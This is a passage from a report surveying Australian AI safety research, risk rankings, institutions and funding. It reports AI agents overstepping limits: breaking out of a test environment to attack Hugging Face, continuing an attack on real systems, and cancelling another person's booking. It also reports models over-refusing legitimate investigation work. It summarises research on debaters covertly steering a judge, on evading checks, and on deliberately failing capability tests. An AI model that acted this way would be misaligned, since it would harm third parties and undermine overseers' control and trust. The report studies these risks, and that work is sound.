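The proportions depend heavily on which frameworks are in the database. In 2024, AI systems were listed as the cause of the risk in 51 per cent of entries and people in 34 per cent. By 2026 the figures were 42 and 38 per cent. The team had added 31 frameworks, mostly by asking for recommendations, so the change need not mean that experts had become less worried about AI systems acting on their own.

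### Are the most-mentioned risks the most dangerous?

The number of frameworks that mention a risk does not measure how dangerous it is. A risk may appear in many frameworks because it is easy to describe, because it has already happened, or because later authors copied earlier ones. Slattery and colleagues accept that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity. They present it as a checklist and common reference, and call for other research to rank the risks.

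Much of the same team then ran a Delphi study to prioritise AI risks, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

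For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or civil rights. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Frameworks covering it in 2024 | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
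|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 20% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 54% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Developers or states racing to release AI | 12% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 37% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 39% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The objection was right. Only 12 per cent of frameworks covered competitive races, but the experts considered them about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. Unfair discrimination, the most widely covered subdomain, was not in the top five.

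These estimates assume that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. In that case, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With "pragmatic" measures, five remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9 per cent. The study did not specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

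The experts thought users and the wider public were most vulnerable to the risks, but governments and the developers of general-purpose models were most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers have too little incentive to act, because a company that slows down bears the disadvantage itself while everyone shares the benefit. They favour measures such as regulation, liability and compulsory insurance.

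### How far to trust the expert estimates

The probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. A loss of US$100 billion and a million deaths count as the same level of harm, which values a life at US$100,000. Governments typically value a life at several million dollars when deciding how much to spend on road safety. Under these thresholds, an expert could expect a catastrophe from fraud or unemployment without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

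The method may also have raised the estimates. People who divide points among several boxes tend to put some in every box, and even with pragmatic measures every risk, including exposure to toxic content, received at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some self-nominated, who rated severity only in their own areas. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates for 2030, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but with much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

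When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their top three concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent and concentration of power second with 24 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity, so the experts' priorities depended partly on how the researchers asked about them.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which publicised the study, was less precise than the study itself. It lists governance failure among the experts' top priorities, but governance failure was not in the study's top five for either severity or concern. The study also did not estimate the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen.

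The Delphi study is still a better guide to priorities than a count of how often each risk is mentioned, because the experts had to consider severity directly. But it measures informed opinion, and there are few past cases to check that opinion against for risks such as misalignment.

### Remedies and laws

The team used similar methods to catalogue ways of reducing AI risks. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), they extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and placed 815 of them in 23 subcategories. They considered sorting the measures by the risk each addresses, but found that more of them fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life cycle and on whether a measure changes technology or an organisation.

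The catalogue lists what people have recommended, which may differ from what works. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises it for relying entirely on published literature and adds categories drawn from responses to real AI incidents.

Another project maps laws and other governance documents. The researchers worked with CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that maintains an archive of such documents. They tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model to classify the rest. By April 2026 they had covered more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). Six documents is a small test for that many. The researchers also warn that the model tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance language (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Governance Map*).

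Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, combined this map with the Delphi study. They examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents and compared the attention each of 14 sectors received with how vulnerable the experts thought it was. For risk $i$ and sector $j$, the gap is

$$D_{i,j}=\frac{v_{i,j}-1}{4}-s_{i,j}$$

Here $v_{i,j}$ is the experts' vulnerability rating from 1 to 5, and $s_{i,j}$ is the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, if the experts rate finance's vulnerability to fraud at 4 and 30 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance, the gap is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45.

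Hung and colleagues then combine a sector's gaps across all 24 risks by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. With only two risks, gaps of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce a score of 0.5, while gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce 0.64.

Given their vulnerability, finance and health care received relatively little attention, while public administration and national security received a lot. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. But the archive usually leaves out general laws that apply to AI, and banks and hospitals already have to follow many of them. Hung and colleagues therefore treat a large gap as a reason to investigate a sector, without concluding that it lacks regulation. Their method also counts mentions and has the same basic weakness as the original repository.

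### How much risk Australians would accept

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at Queensland who worked on both the repository and the Delphi study, has also compared expert estimates of AI risk with the level of risk the public will tolerate. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Noetel reported that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel put the risk from AI at 4,000 times that of flying based on forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times based on AI experts' estimates. According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), the survey was the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, whose technical report is dated 26 November 2025.

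Noetel compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day and describes this as the risk Australians "currently face". This is misleading because nobody expects AI to kill people steadily at that rate. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000 a year, or about 45 million by 2100. A 0.5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 would produce roughly the same average number of deaths, although the most likely number would be zero.

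Counting a small chance of an enormous disaster is reasonable, but the 94 per cent may not have had one in mind. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as flying could be thinking of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot. The headline figure therefore compares a standard people may hold for everyday products with a forecast about all of humanity.

Other questions in the survey avoid this problem because they state the risk of catastrophe. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For comparison, Noetel cites forecasters' estimates of a 2 to 12 per cent risk of catastrophe by 2100.

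These answers are good evidence that many Australians would put safety ahead of speed if they believed the estimates. They are weaker evidence of what people would accept in practice, because the respondents gave up nothing by supporting a delay and the question assumed that the delay would work.

### Who uses the repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository and related projects, counts more than 360 citations of its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. Its websites have had more than 370,000 users. Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, used the repository and the catalogue of remedies to build a framework linking regulations to risks and controls. The initiative uses its taxonomy to sort cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses.

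*GAF-Guard* (2025) describes an open-source library that combines the repository with risk lists from IBM and the American standards agency NIST and can suggest which risks matter for a particular use of AI. Australia's federal government cited the repository in its proposal for mandatory AI guardrails, according to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*.

These examples show that the repository has saved other people the work of compiling their own lists, but not that an organisation using it catches more problems. Testing that would require a comparison with organisations that use something else.

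### Queensland's share of the work

Only two of the 2024 paper's ten authors, Jess Graham and Noetel, listed the University of Queensland. The lead author, Peter Slattery, listed MIT and Ready Research, as did Alexander Saeri and Emily Grundy. Ready Research is a separate research organisation to which Noetel also belonged. In the 2026 journal version, four of the ten listed Queensland, and Noetel was the corresponding author. Coefficient Giving, the American funder that later backed Resolution, paid for the work.

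Queensland had a larger role in the Delphi study. Saeri and Graham, the first two authors, were by then at both the university and MIT, and Noetel wrote the first draft and worked on the analysis. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the collection or interpretation of the data. The September 2026 study of American governance lists no Queensland affiliation, although Saeri was an author.

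The repository is therefore a joint product of MIT and Queensland, and researchers at both still maintain it. They review suggestions twice a year and have promised to label it an archive if they can no longer keep it up to date.

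## Government demand for alignment research, 2024 to 2026

Australian researchers on advanced AI mostly chose their own questions and then looked for funding. The federal government had wanted help with ethics principles, military machines and advice for business, but had not asked for alignment research. In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, in which governments committed to advancing the science of AI safety. By 2026 the federal government was funding alignment work at CSIRO and abroad.

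### Two forums in Sydney

The University of Sydney hosted the first Australian AI Safety Forum in November 2024. The organisers included Daniel Murfet and Liam Carroll from the Melbourne mathematics group, Alexander Saeri from the risk repository and Kimberlee Weatherall from ADM+S. Marcus Hutter, Seth Lazar and Qinghua Lu were among the speakers. Weatherall told ADM+S that the introductory talks tried to create common ground between researchers from very different disciplines. A deputy secretary of the federal industry department opened the event, but the Gradient Institute lists only university bodies, two research non-profits and the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as supporters.

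The department sponsored the second forum, on 7 and 8 July 2026, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026*. Some of the research presented there came from outside the universities. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an account by a software engineer who attended, describes how Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Lyptus estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Among leading models released since 2024, the horizon has doubled about every six months.

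Limited to two million tokens (fragments of text), GPT-5.5 solved 80.7 per cent of the tasks and had a horizon of about 5.1 hours. Lyptus then let it retry its failures with up to 50 million tokens. It solved 92.4 per cent, and its horizon exceeded 12 hours, the most the tasks can reliably measure. Some of the gain came from having a second attempt, and nobody was defending the targets. Even so, a tester with little computing power could seriously underestimate a model. This matters for Australia because several speakers thought the country could not compete in building frontier models and should specialise in testing them.

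### Australia's AI Safety Institute

The government announced Australia's AI Safety Institute in late 2025 as part of its National AI Plan. The institute, which is part of the industry department, tests new AI models and applications, helps regulators and agencies respond to harms, and represents Australia's interests in international work on AI governance. The institute says it also has agreements with frontier AI companies to collaborate on safety and security.

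At the time of the announcement, techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* reported that the institute would be able to ensure that companies obeyed Australian law. By July 2026, the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, was describing it as working with regulators "without being a regulator itself". It will therefore have to persuade somebody else to act if it finds a dangerous fault in a model.

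The institute began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, Charlton told the July audience in *AI Safety Forum*. In May, it had signed agreements to share testing methods and expertise with its British and Canadian counterparts. Paul Salmon, a safety scientist, was joining Kate Conroy's team to lead its research.

Charlton also described two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, led to the institute's first publication, which GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered in August. It examines the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact, which few of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository mention. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, which can jam even when every driver obeys the rules. A malicious instruction or a simple error could also spread from one agent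 to the next, with no organisation able to see the whole chain. According to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, many businesses are already deploying agents or preparing to.

The other project, with CSIRO, is on alignment. The government's ordinary security advice now also covers misalignment. *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, an alert from the federal cyber security centre, advises organisations on reducing the risks.

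### Joint tests and international reports

Australia is a founding member of a network of national institutes that test AI systems together. In an exercise led by Singapore, members tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. People and another AI model marked the answers, and the two did not always agree. A country that relied on automatic marking could therefore miss failures in its own languages.

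Britain, Singapore and Japan led a later exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia drew on researchers from Data61, UNSW's AI Institute, the Gradient Institute and two companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The main aim was to improve the tests rather than rank the models. An agent might process a refund correctly but send the customer's address to a stranger, so testers have to check its steps as well as the result.

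Australians have also advised on the International AI Safety Report. The materials scientist Bronwyn Fox represented the country on the expert panel for the first edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). Liming Zhu of Data61 had taken over by October 2025, when the department's *First key update* (2025) appeared, and he also held the role for the 2026 edition. The other Australian contributors the department names for the update are the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy, none of which is a university. Zhu also works on AI risk and accountability for the OECD and on international AI standards.

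Australia is less prominent in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of priorities for safety research. Its steering committee members come mainly from institutions in Singapore, China and North America.

### Winning a debate honestly while steering the judge

The alignment project that Charlton announced is about scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as trying to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. In one method, debate, two capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Earlier theory mostly examined whether the judge would reach the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else a debater can achieve while the verdict stays right. The three CSIRO researchers worked with Australia's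 AI Safety Institute and received funding from the institute's department. CSIRO's October 2026 report for the institute, *Epistemic safety in scalable oversight*, also examines how a system can answer correctly and still distort its overseer's beliefs.

In one example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It also aims to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about. It can do this without lying, and while still leading the judge to the correct verdict, by choosing true evidence that hints at poor maintenance over equally good evidence that does not.

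Holland and colleagues describe the debater as having two objectives. The task objective, $\Phi$, is to win the debate. The latent objective, $\Psi$, is whatever else it wants from the exchange. The danger is that it will choose its strategy, $\sigma$, to solve

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(\sigma)+\lambda\Psi(\sigma)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma)]\ge\gamma$$

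Here $\lambda$ is the importance of the latent objective to the debater, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable task performance. Usually many strategies are good enough, so the debater has some freedom to choose among them.

The paper measures the latent objective as the amount of information, in bits, that the judge's view of the debate contains about the hidden question. The measure is 0 if the debate reveals nothing and 1 if it settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand. An appendix shows that even an honest answer can contain such information. Suppose a program has to find any one marked cell in a table, and one half of the table, left or right, contains three-quarters of the marked cells. A program that searches at random will return a cell from the fuller half three times in four, so its answer provides about 0.19 bits about which half is fuller. If the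 program already knew which half was fuller, it could search that half more often and reveal more information, and every answer would still be correct.

The main theorems concern a debate about a long computation, some of whose steps may rely on human judgement. At each step, the debater states the probability that the next bit in the record is 1. If a cross-examiner accepts this probability, the protocol uses it to draw the bit at random. If the cross-examiner challenges it, the judge checks only that step, so the judge can oversee a computation far too long to repeat. A biased debater estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it up or down by a small amount, $\Delta$, depending on the answer to the hidden question.

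Holland and colleagues prove that the shift barely affects the outcome if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. A debater who should win 80 per cent of the time would still win between 78.7 and 81.3 per cent of the time. But over $T$ steps, the information revealed is at least proportional to

$$h\cdot\min\{1,\ \Delta^2T\}$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about the hidden question. Until it reaches its ceiling, this minimum doubles when the debate is twice as long and quadruples when the shift is twice as large.

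The smallest possible $d$ is 150, so the shift has to stay below 1/2,400. At that size, $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This estimate is rough because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, but it suggests that this form of bias is mainly a problem in very long computations. A debater that chooses between pieces of evidence, as in the bridge example, might need far fewer steps.

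As a partial remedy, the cross-examiner can also challenge the debater's figures from the last $W$ steps together if they have leaned the same way, and the judge then checks all of them. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater that shifts its figures by $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more wins less than 1 per cent of the time. This guarantee covers none of the shifts that the original rules tolerate unless $W$ exceeds 256, and a larger $W$ means more work for the judge. The check also averages the errors, so a debater could evade it by shifting some figures up and others down. Holland and colleagues claim only to have limited the strategy they studied.

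They did not test language models or human judges. Their measure also treats helpful and misleading information alike. If neglected maintenance really damaged the bridge, a judge who learns this is better informed. In a footnote, they suggest measuring how close the judge's beliefs come to the ones the debater wanted. This would measure manipulation better, but researchers would have to know how the judge interprets evidence.

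### Zhu's case against relying on one trustworthy AI

In an August 2026 CSIRO article, *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality*, Zhu argued more broadly that AI agents reach goals in ways that nobody anticipated. In an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents broke out of the test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, because they inferred that it might have the answers. In Australia, an AI personal assistant cancelled somebody else's gym class booking after a user asked it to move them up the waiting list.

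More rules would help, but an agent has to recognise when a rule applies. In one test, Anthropic told agents that they were in a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One agent continued its attack after noticing signs that it was on the open internet. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to investigate the attack on its systems, the models refused because they could not tell that Hugging Face was the victim.

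A second AI system could check an agent's plans before the agent acts. Yoshua Bengio has proposed one, called Scientist AI, that would predict the consequences of an action without pursuing its own goals. Zhu agrees that a bad plan is much easier to recognise than to anticipate, but points out that the supervisor may also be wrong. CSIRO therefore wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

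Zhu is right that no single AI should have to be perfect, but extra layers help only if they fail in different circumstances. The same condition limited Data61's earlier guardrails. Checking plans works only if the agent writes down what it will actually do. The debate paper raises a problem for human approval, because a supervisor whose warnings were all correct could still influence the person who makes the final decision.

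Zhu also argues that organisations and countries may need to control these supervisors themselves instead of leaving them to overseas AI providers. Australia has no frontier developer, so it would probably have to build a capable supervisor from a foreign model. It could control when the supervisor intervenes but would still depend on training done elsewhere.

### The Alignment Project

Australia's AI Safety Institute also helps fund alignment research through the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The Australian institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined as funders in early 2026, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, but the announcement does not give Australia's share.

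The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The successful projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the UK institute's alignment researchers.

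The announcement describes three of the projects, all led from North America. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is developing Scientist AI. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable, and economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to give AI systems the right incentives.

The economists' work is relevant to CSIRO's. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to deal with an AI agent whose abilities and preferences are unknown. It assumes that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. For example, a model could deliberately fail a hacking test, but it could not pass one without being able to hack. The aim is to design rules that give the agent an incentive to reveal its abilities and follow instructions. Holland and colleagues suggest that this approach might help reduce the freedom their debaters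 exploit.

The UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second round in mid-2026 but has since closed applications. The institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Australian researchers who missed the first round will have to apply for the other academic grants the institute expects to offer.

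## How much of the work is alignment or catastrophic-risk research

Alignment and catastrophic-risk research accounts for a small share of the grants and staff in Australian work on AI safety and ethics. Australian papers on AI safety in the broadest sense are cited unusually often, but there is no reliable count of how many concern alignment or catastrophic risk.

This report again classifies each project by the failure it aims to prevent, whatever its label. A strict count includes only alignment and catastrophic-risk research, while a wider count adds responsible AI engineering.

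### Public grants

Searching grant records for "alignment", "AI safety", "catastrophic risk", "fairness" and "responsible AI", then adding up the money, could give a misleading total. In the Australian Research Council's public database of 34,977 grants, a search for "AI" and "safety" would return a University of Melbourne hub for the construction industry. A search for artificial intelligence and words beginning with "align" would return a James Cook University hub for tropical fish farming, which "aligns with government priorities in food security". A University of Queensland hub for "quantum safety testing" protects data from quantum computers. The three hubs hold $14.8 million in total.

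The search would also miss relevant projects. CivicGraph's *Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLMs* describes an ARC project at the University of Sydney on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. The project's summary describes this work in terms of security and vulnerabilities. No sound count exists, and producing one would require reading the project summaries.

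Counting by field of research misses some of the relevant work. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI* (2025), the ARC put $240 million into projects with AI field codes from 2010 to 2023, mostly through individual grants. That total excludes the $33.4 million for ADM+S, the largest grant in the area, and probably also excludes funding for philosophers such as Seth Lazar.

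Seven ARC grants with known amounts, including two fellowships on the social effects of AI, show how the rule works. One fellowship funds research on misplaced trust in chatbots and voice assistants (CivicGraph, *Reimagining AI answer systems for critical AI literacy in Australia*). The other is on how Australians use AI for spiritual guidance (University of Notre Dame Australia, *Notre Dame awarded ARC Future Fellowship to explore how AI impacts spirituality*, 2026).

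| Grant | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ADM+S | $33.4 million | AI ethics |
| AI answer systems, University of Technology Sydney | $1.27 million | AI ethics |
| AI and spirituality, Notre Dame | $1.15 million | AI ethics |
| AI in insurance, ANU | $0.50 million | AI ethics |
| Lazar's fellowship, ANU | $1.0 million | Doubtful: it also helped fund the paper on military cyber agents |
| Jailbreaks, University of Sydney | $0.73 million | Doubtful: it defends against human attackers, but by studying basic weaknesses in models |
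| Human and artificial intelligence compared, ANU | $0.44 million | Doubtful: it is about when to trust AI |

The ethics grants total $36.3 million and the doubtful ones $2.2 million. None is plainly for alignment or catastrophic risk, so the share under the strict definition is between zero and 6 per cent. If responsible AI engineering counts as safety, the Sydney project is no longer doubtful and the minimum share rises to 2 per cent. These grants are examples, so the shares are not national estimates. The shares also depend heavily on one grant, ADM+S. Without it, the ethics total falls to $2.9 million, while the doubtful total stays at $2.2 million.

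Other cases are doubtful in different ways:

- CivicGraph's *Philosophical Foundations of Mechanistic Understanding in AI* lists an early-career award at Macquarie University for connecting a system's internal mechanisms with its behaviour. This could help researchers find hidden goals, but the project's aim is a general theory. The listed amount, $47,510, cannot be the whole of a normal award. The Australian Research Council's *Selection Report* puts the salary contribution alone at $126,693 a year for three years.
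- ARDC's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award* records a project on whether artificial agents can be responsible for what they do. It belongs to AI ethics if the question is whom to blame, but a theory of agency could also be useful in alignment.
- An ARC Discovery Project supported Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's paper on pessimistic agents. The paper is alignment research, but the grant may have been for Hutter's wider theory.

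Counting projects by investigator is no more reliable. ADM+S (2025) reports that nine of the 536 Discovery Projects announced in October 2025 included members of the centre. But the members' projects it lists include one on informal sperm donation and one on how foreign conflicts divide Australians. Another aims to stop language models from making things up, which is responsible AI engineering.

The AI topics the ARC highlighted among the 2026 fellowships were misinformation, AI in schools and sexualised deepfakes, according to Australian Manufacturing's *$344M ARC investment to support research across Australia*. These topics are consistent with the seven grants, but they are weak evidence about the other fellowships because funders choose highlights for their public appeal.

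An ARC count would also understate alignment research because much of its funding comes from elsewhere. Foundations have supported both the Collective and the MINT Lab. According to Stone in *MINT Secures ~USD1m Grant for Language Model Agents Research*, the aims of the lab's Templeton grant included proposals for a safe, decentralised economy of language model agents.

### People

No register of Australian AI safety researchers exists either. A minimum count can start from people who have written papers on misaligned goals, oversight or catastrophic risk and whose latest known post is in Australia. Leaving out non-profits and people who have moved abroad, the work described so far yields 14 names:

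| Employer | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Federation, Deakin and UNSW | Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale, Richard Dazeley, Francisco Cruz | Agents with several objectives |
| ANU and QUT | Daniel Kilov, Secil Yanik Guyot, Aaron Snoswell | Tests of moral competence |
| CSIRO | The three authors of the debate paper | Scalable oversight |
| University of Queensland | Michael Noetel, Alexander Saeri, Jess Graham | Ranking of AI risks |
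| Monash | Susan Wei | Mathematics of neural network training |

Few of the 14 researchers work full-time on alignment or catastrophic risk. The moral competence tests were hard to classify, and excluding them reduces the count to 11. Counting research on adversarial images and backdoors as alignment would add James Bailey, Sarah Erfani and Benjamin Rubinstein at Melbourne. Hutter and Lazar have kept ANU titles, but their main jobs are abroad.

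Including responsible AI engineering would raise the total much more. Lu reports in *Software Systems Research Group* that the Data61 group has about 40 full-time scientists and engineers, and counting them all would bring the total to more than 50. That total is too high, because one of the group's five teams studies diversity and inclusion in AI, and the group also works on topics such as quantum software and tools for building programs without writing code.

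ADM+S has 230 members, compared with 14 people on the list. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the centre counts members of every kind and the list includes only named authors. But even if adding students and unnamed colleagues tripled the list, ADM+S would still have more than five times as many people.

Surveys give no firmer total. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel*, a study of career barriers in Australia and New Zealand, covered 17 people working in AI safety and 20 who hoped to. Their preferred careers included policy and building the safety movement as well as research. Cyber Daily reported that the charity Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the planned national institute. Neither survey counted everyone in the field, and the larger number probably reflects a broader definition of the field.

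### Papers, and a comparison with Canada

Canada has about 41 million people, compared with Australia's 27 million, and a similar standard of living. The best figures on papers come from *AI safety*, published by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). The last row of the table comes from the Australian Academy of Science.

| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 1,186 | 1,486 |
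| The same, per million people | 44 | 36 |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 177% | 137% |
| Citations per article | 50.9 | 39.8 |
| Highly cited articles | 230 | 209 |
| All AI publications per million people, 2024 | 69.9 | 70.7 |

Australia produces about as much AI research per person as Canada, and somewhat more research that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) classes as AI safety. This does not mean that it produces more alignment research. *Still a drop in the bucket* describes ETO's definition of safety as very broad and its totals as estimates. ETO selects articles with a machine learning model, which sometimes includes irrelevant ones. An article with one Australian author counts as Australian, however many foreign co-authors it has.

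CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses "AI safety" mainly for technical research on unintended behaviour and sets aside legal, political and social research. This stricter definition would remove most of ADM+S's work from the list. It would also remove the AI Risk Repository and Tim Dubber and Lazar's paper on military cyber agents, though both deal directly with catastrophe.

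*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to a count of alignment and catastrophic-risk research. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts: safety of frontier systems, including misalignment; reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general research. The first class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent. The study doesn't break its figures down by country, but its data and code are public, so somebody could do so.

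Even then, the result would represent Australian research poorly. Philosophers such as J. Dmitri Gallow publish in journals, and Data61's engineers often write for software conferences. The safety class also includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness, so Melbourne's work on altered images would be counted with alignment. Only 27 papers are on the theory of agents, which Hutter's group at ANU studies.

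Public funding in Australia and Canada is hard to compare directly. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects joined the Alignment Project, each with C$165,000 for a year and a possible second year. One uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, and another estimates the chance of failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. A third studies whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it. The fourth uses simulated physics data, whose true structure researchers know, to study what models learn. Three of the four project leaders hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research posts under Canada's national AI strategy.

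The four grants brought Canada's national AI safety research programme to 16 projects. The programme also covers fake evidence in court and inequality between languages, so it is not purely for alignment. Australia also helps pay for the Alignment Project, but the UK AI Security Institute's announcement does not give the number of Australian recipients. Charlton has described two domestic research projects. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three research interests: how AI behaves in complex settings, how risks change as it interacts with people and organisations, and how to measure those risks better. These could include alignment but do not make it a priority.

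### Influence abroad

Australian papers average more citations than those of any other country among ETO's ten largest producers, including the United States, which averages 48.1. This is mostly because of 230 highly cited articles, which account for about 72 per cent of Australia's citations. The rest average about 18 each, compared with 16 for the equivalent Canadian papers. These figures show that Australians have contributed to influential work on safe or responsible AI, but ETO's definition is too broad to show whether alignment researchers rely on it.

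The work that governments and companies have taken up is mostly responsible AI engineering and the cataloguing of risks. Lu lists contributions to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and to work on measuring AI with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, MIT and the Canadian institute Mila. Taking part in a working group is weaker evidence of influence than a rule or product that would have been different without the research. Credo AI's framework is stronger evidence for the influence of the AI Risk Repository, though MIT shares the credit. Neither example shows that a frontier developer has changed how it trains or tests models.

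Australia's clearest influence on alignment is through research that began there and continued elsewhere. The method for estimating the learning coefficient is an Australian contribution because Daniel Murfet, Wei and Edmund Lau developed it in Melbourne. Resolution's future results will be Australian contributions only where its Melbourne staff produce them.

With the same separation, the ANU group's record looks smaller but still substantial. Its papers on wireheading, self-modification and death were Australian research. Jan Leike worked on learning from human preferences after moving to DeepMind, so ANU can claim some credit for training a future head of alignment research, but not for the technique. ANU can't claim credit for Shane Legg's training or research, because Legg never studied there. Lau's move to the UK AI Security Institute and Tom Everitt's to DeepMind also suggest that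 employers abroad valued what they had learned in Australia.

Ryan Kidd, who trained as a physicist at the University of Queensland, helps run MATS, an American programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* ranks MATS first among organisations behind safety papers, with 48. Kidd's training in Queensland does not make those papers Australian work. Still, Australia has had more influence on alignment than its current staff would suggest, judging by the number of former students in important posts.

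### Has Australia missed the main danger?

Someone who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger from AI could conclude that Australia has funded the wrong research. The timing supports this view, because Australia had one of the first university groups in the field and lost it just before the field grew. Hutter left for DeepMind in 2019, when the three machine learning conferences accepted a total of nine safety papers. In 2026, two of those conferences accepted a total of 999.

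But the criticism applies better to funders than to researchers. In 2016 the ANU theorists were studying agents that seize control of their own rewards, and Vamplew's group turned to safety in 2018. Public funding on the scale of the ADM+S grant went to research on the social effects of automated decisions, which were already harming people.

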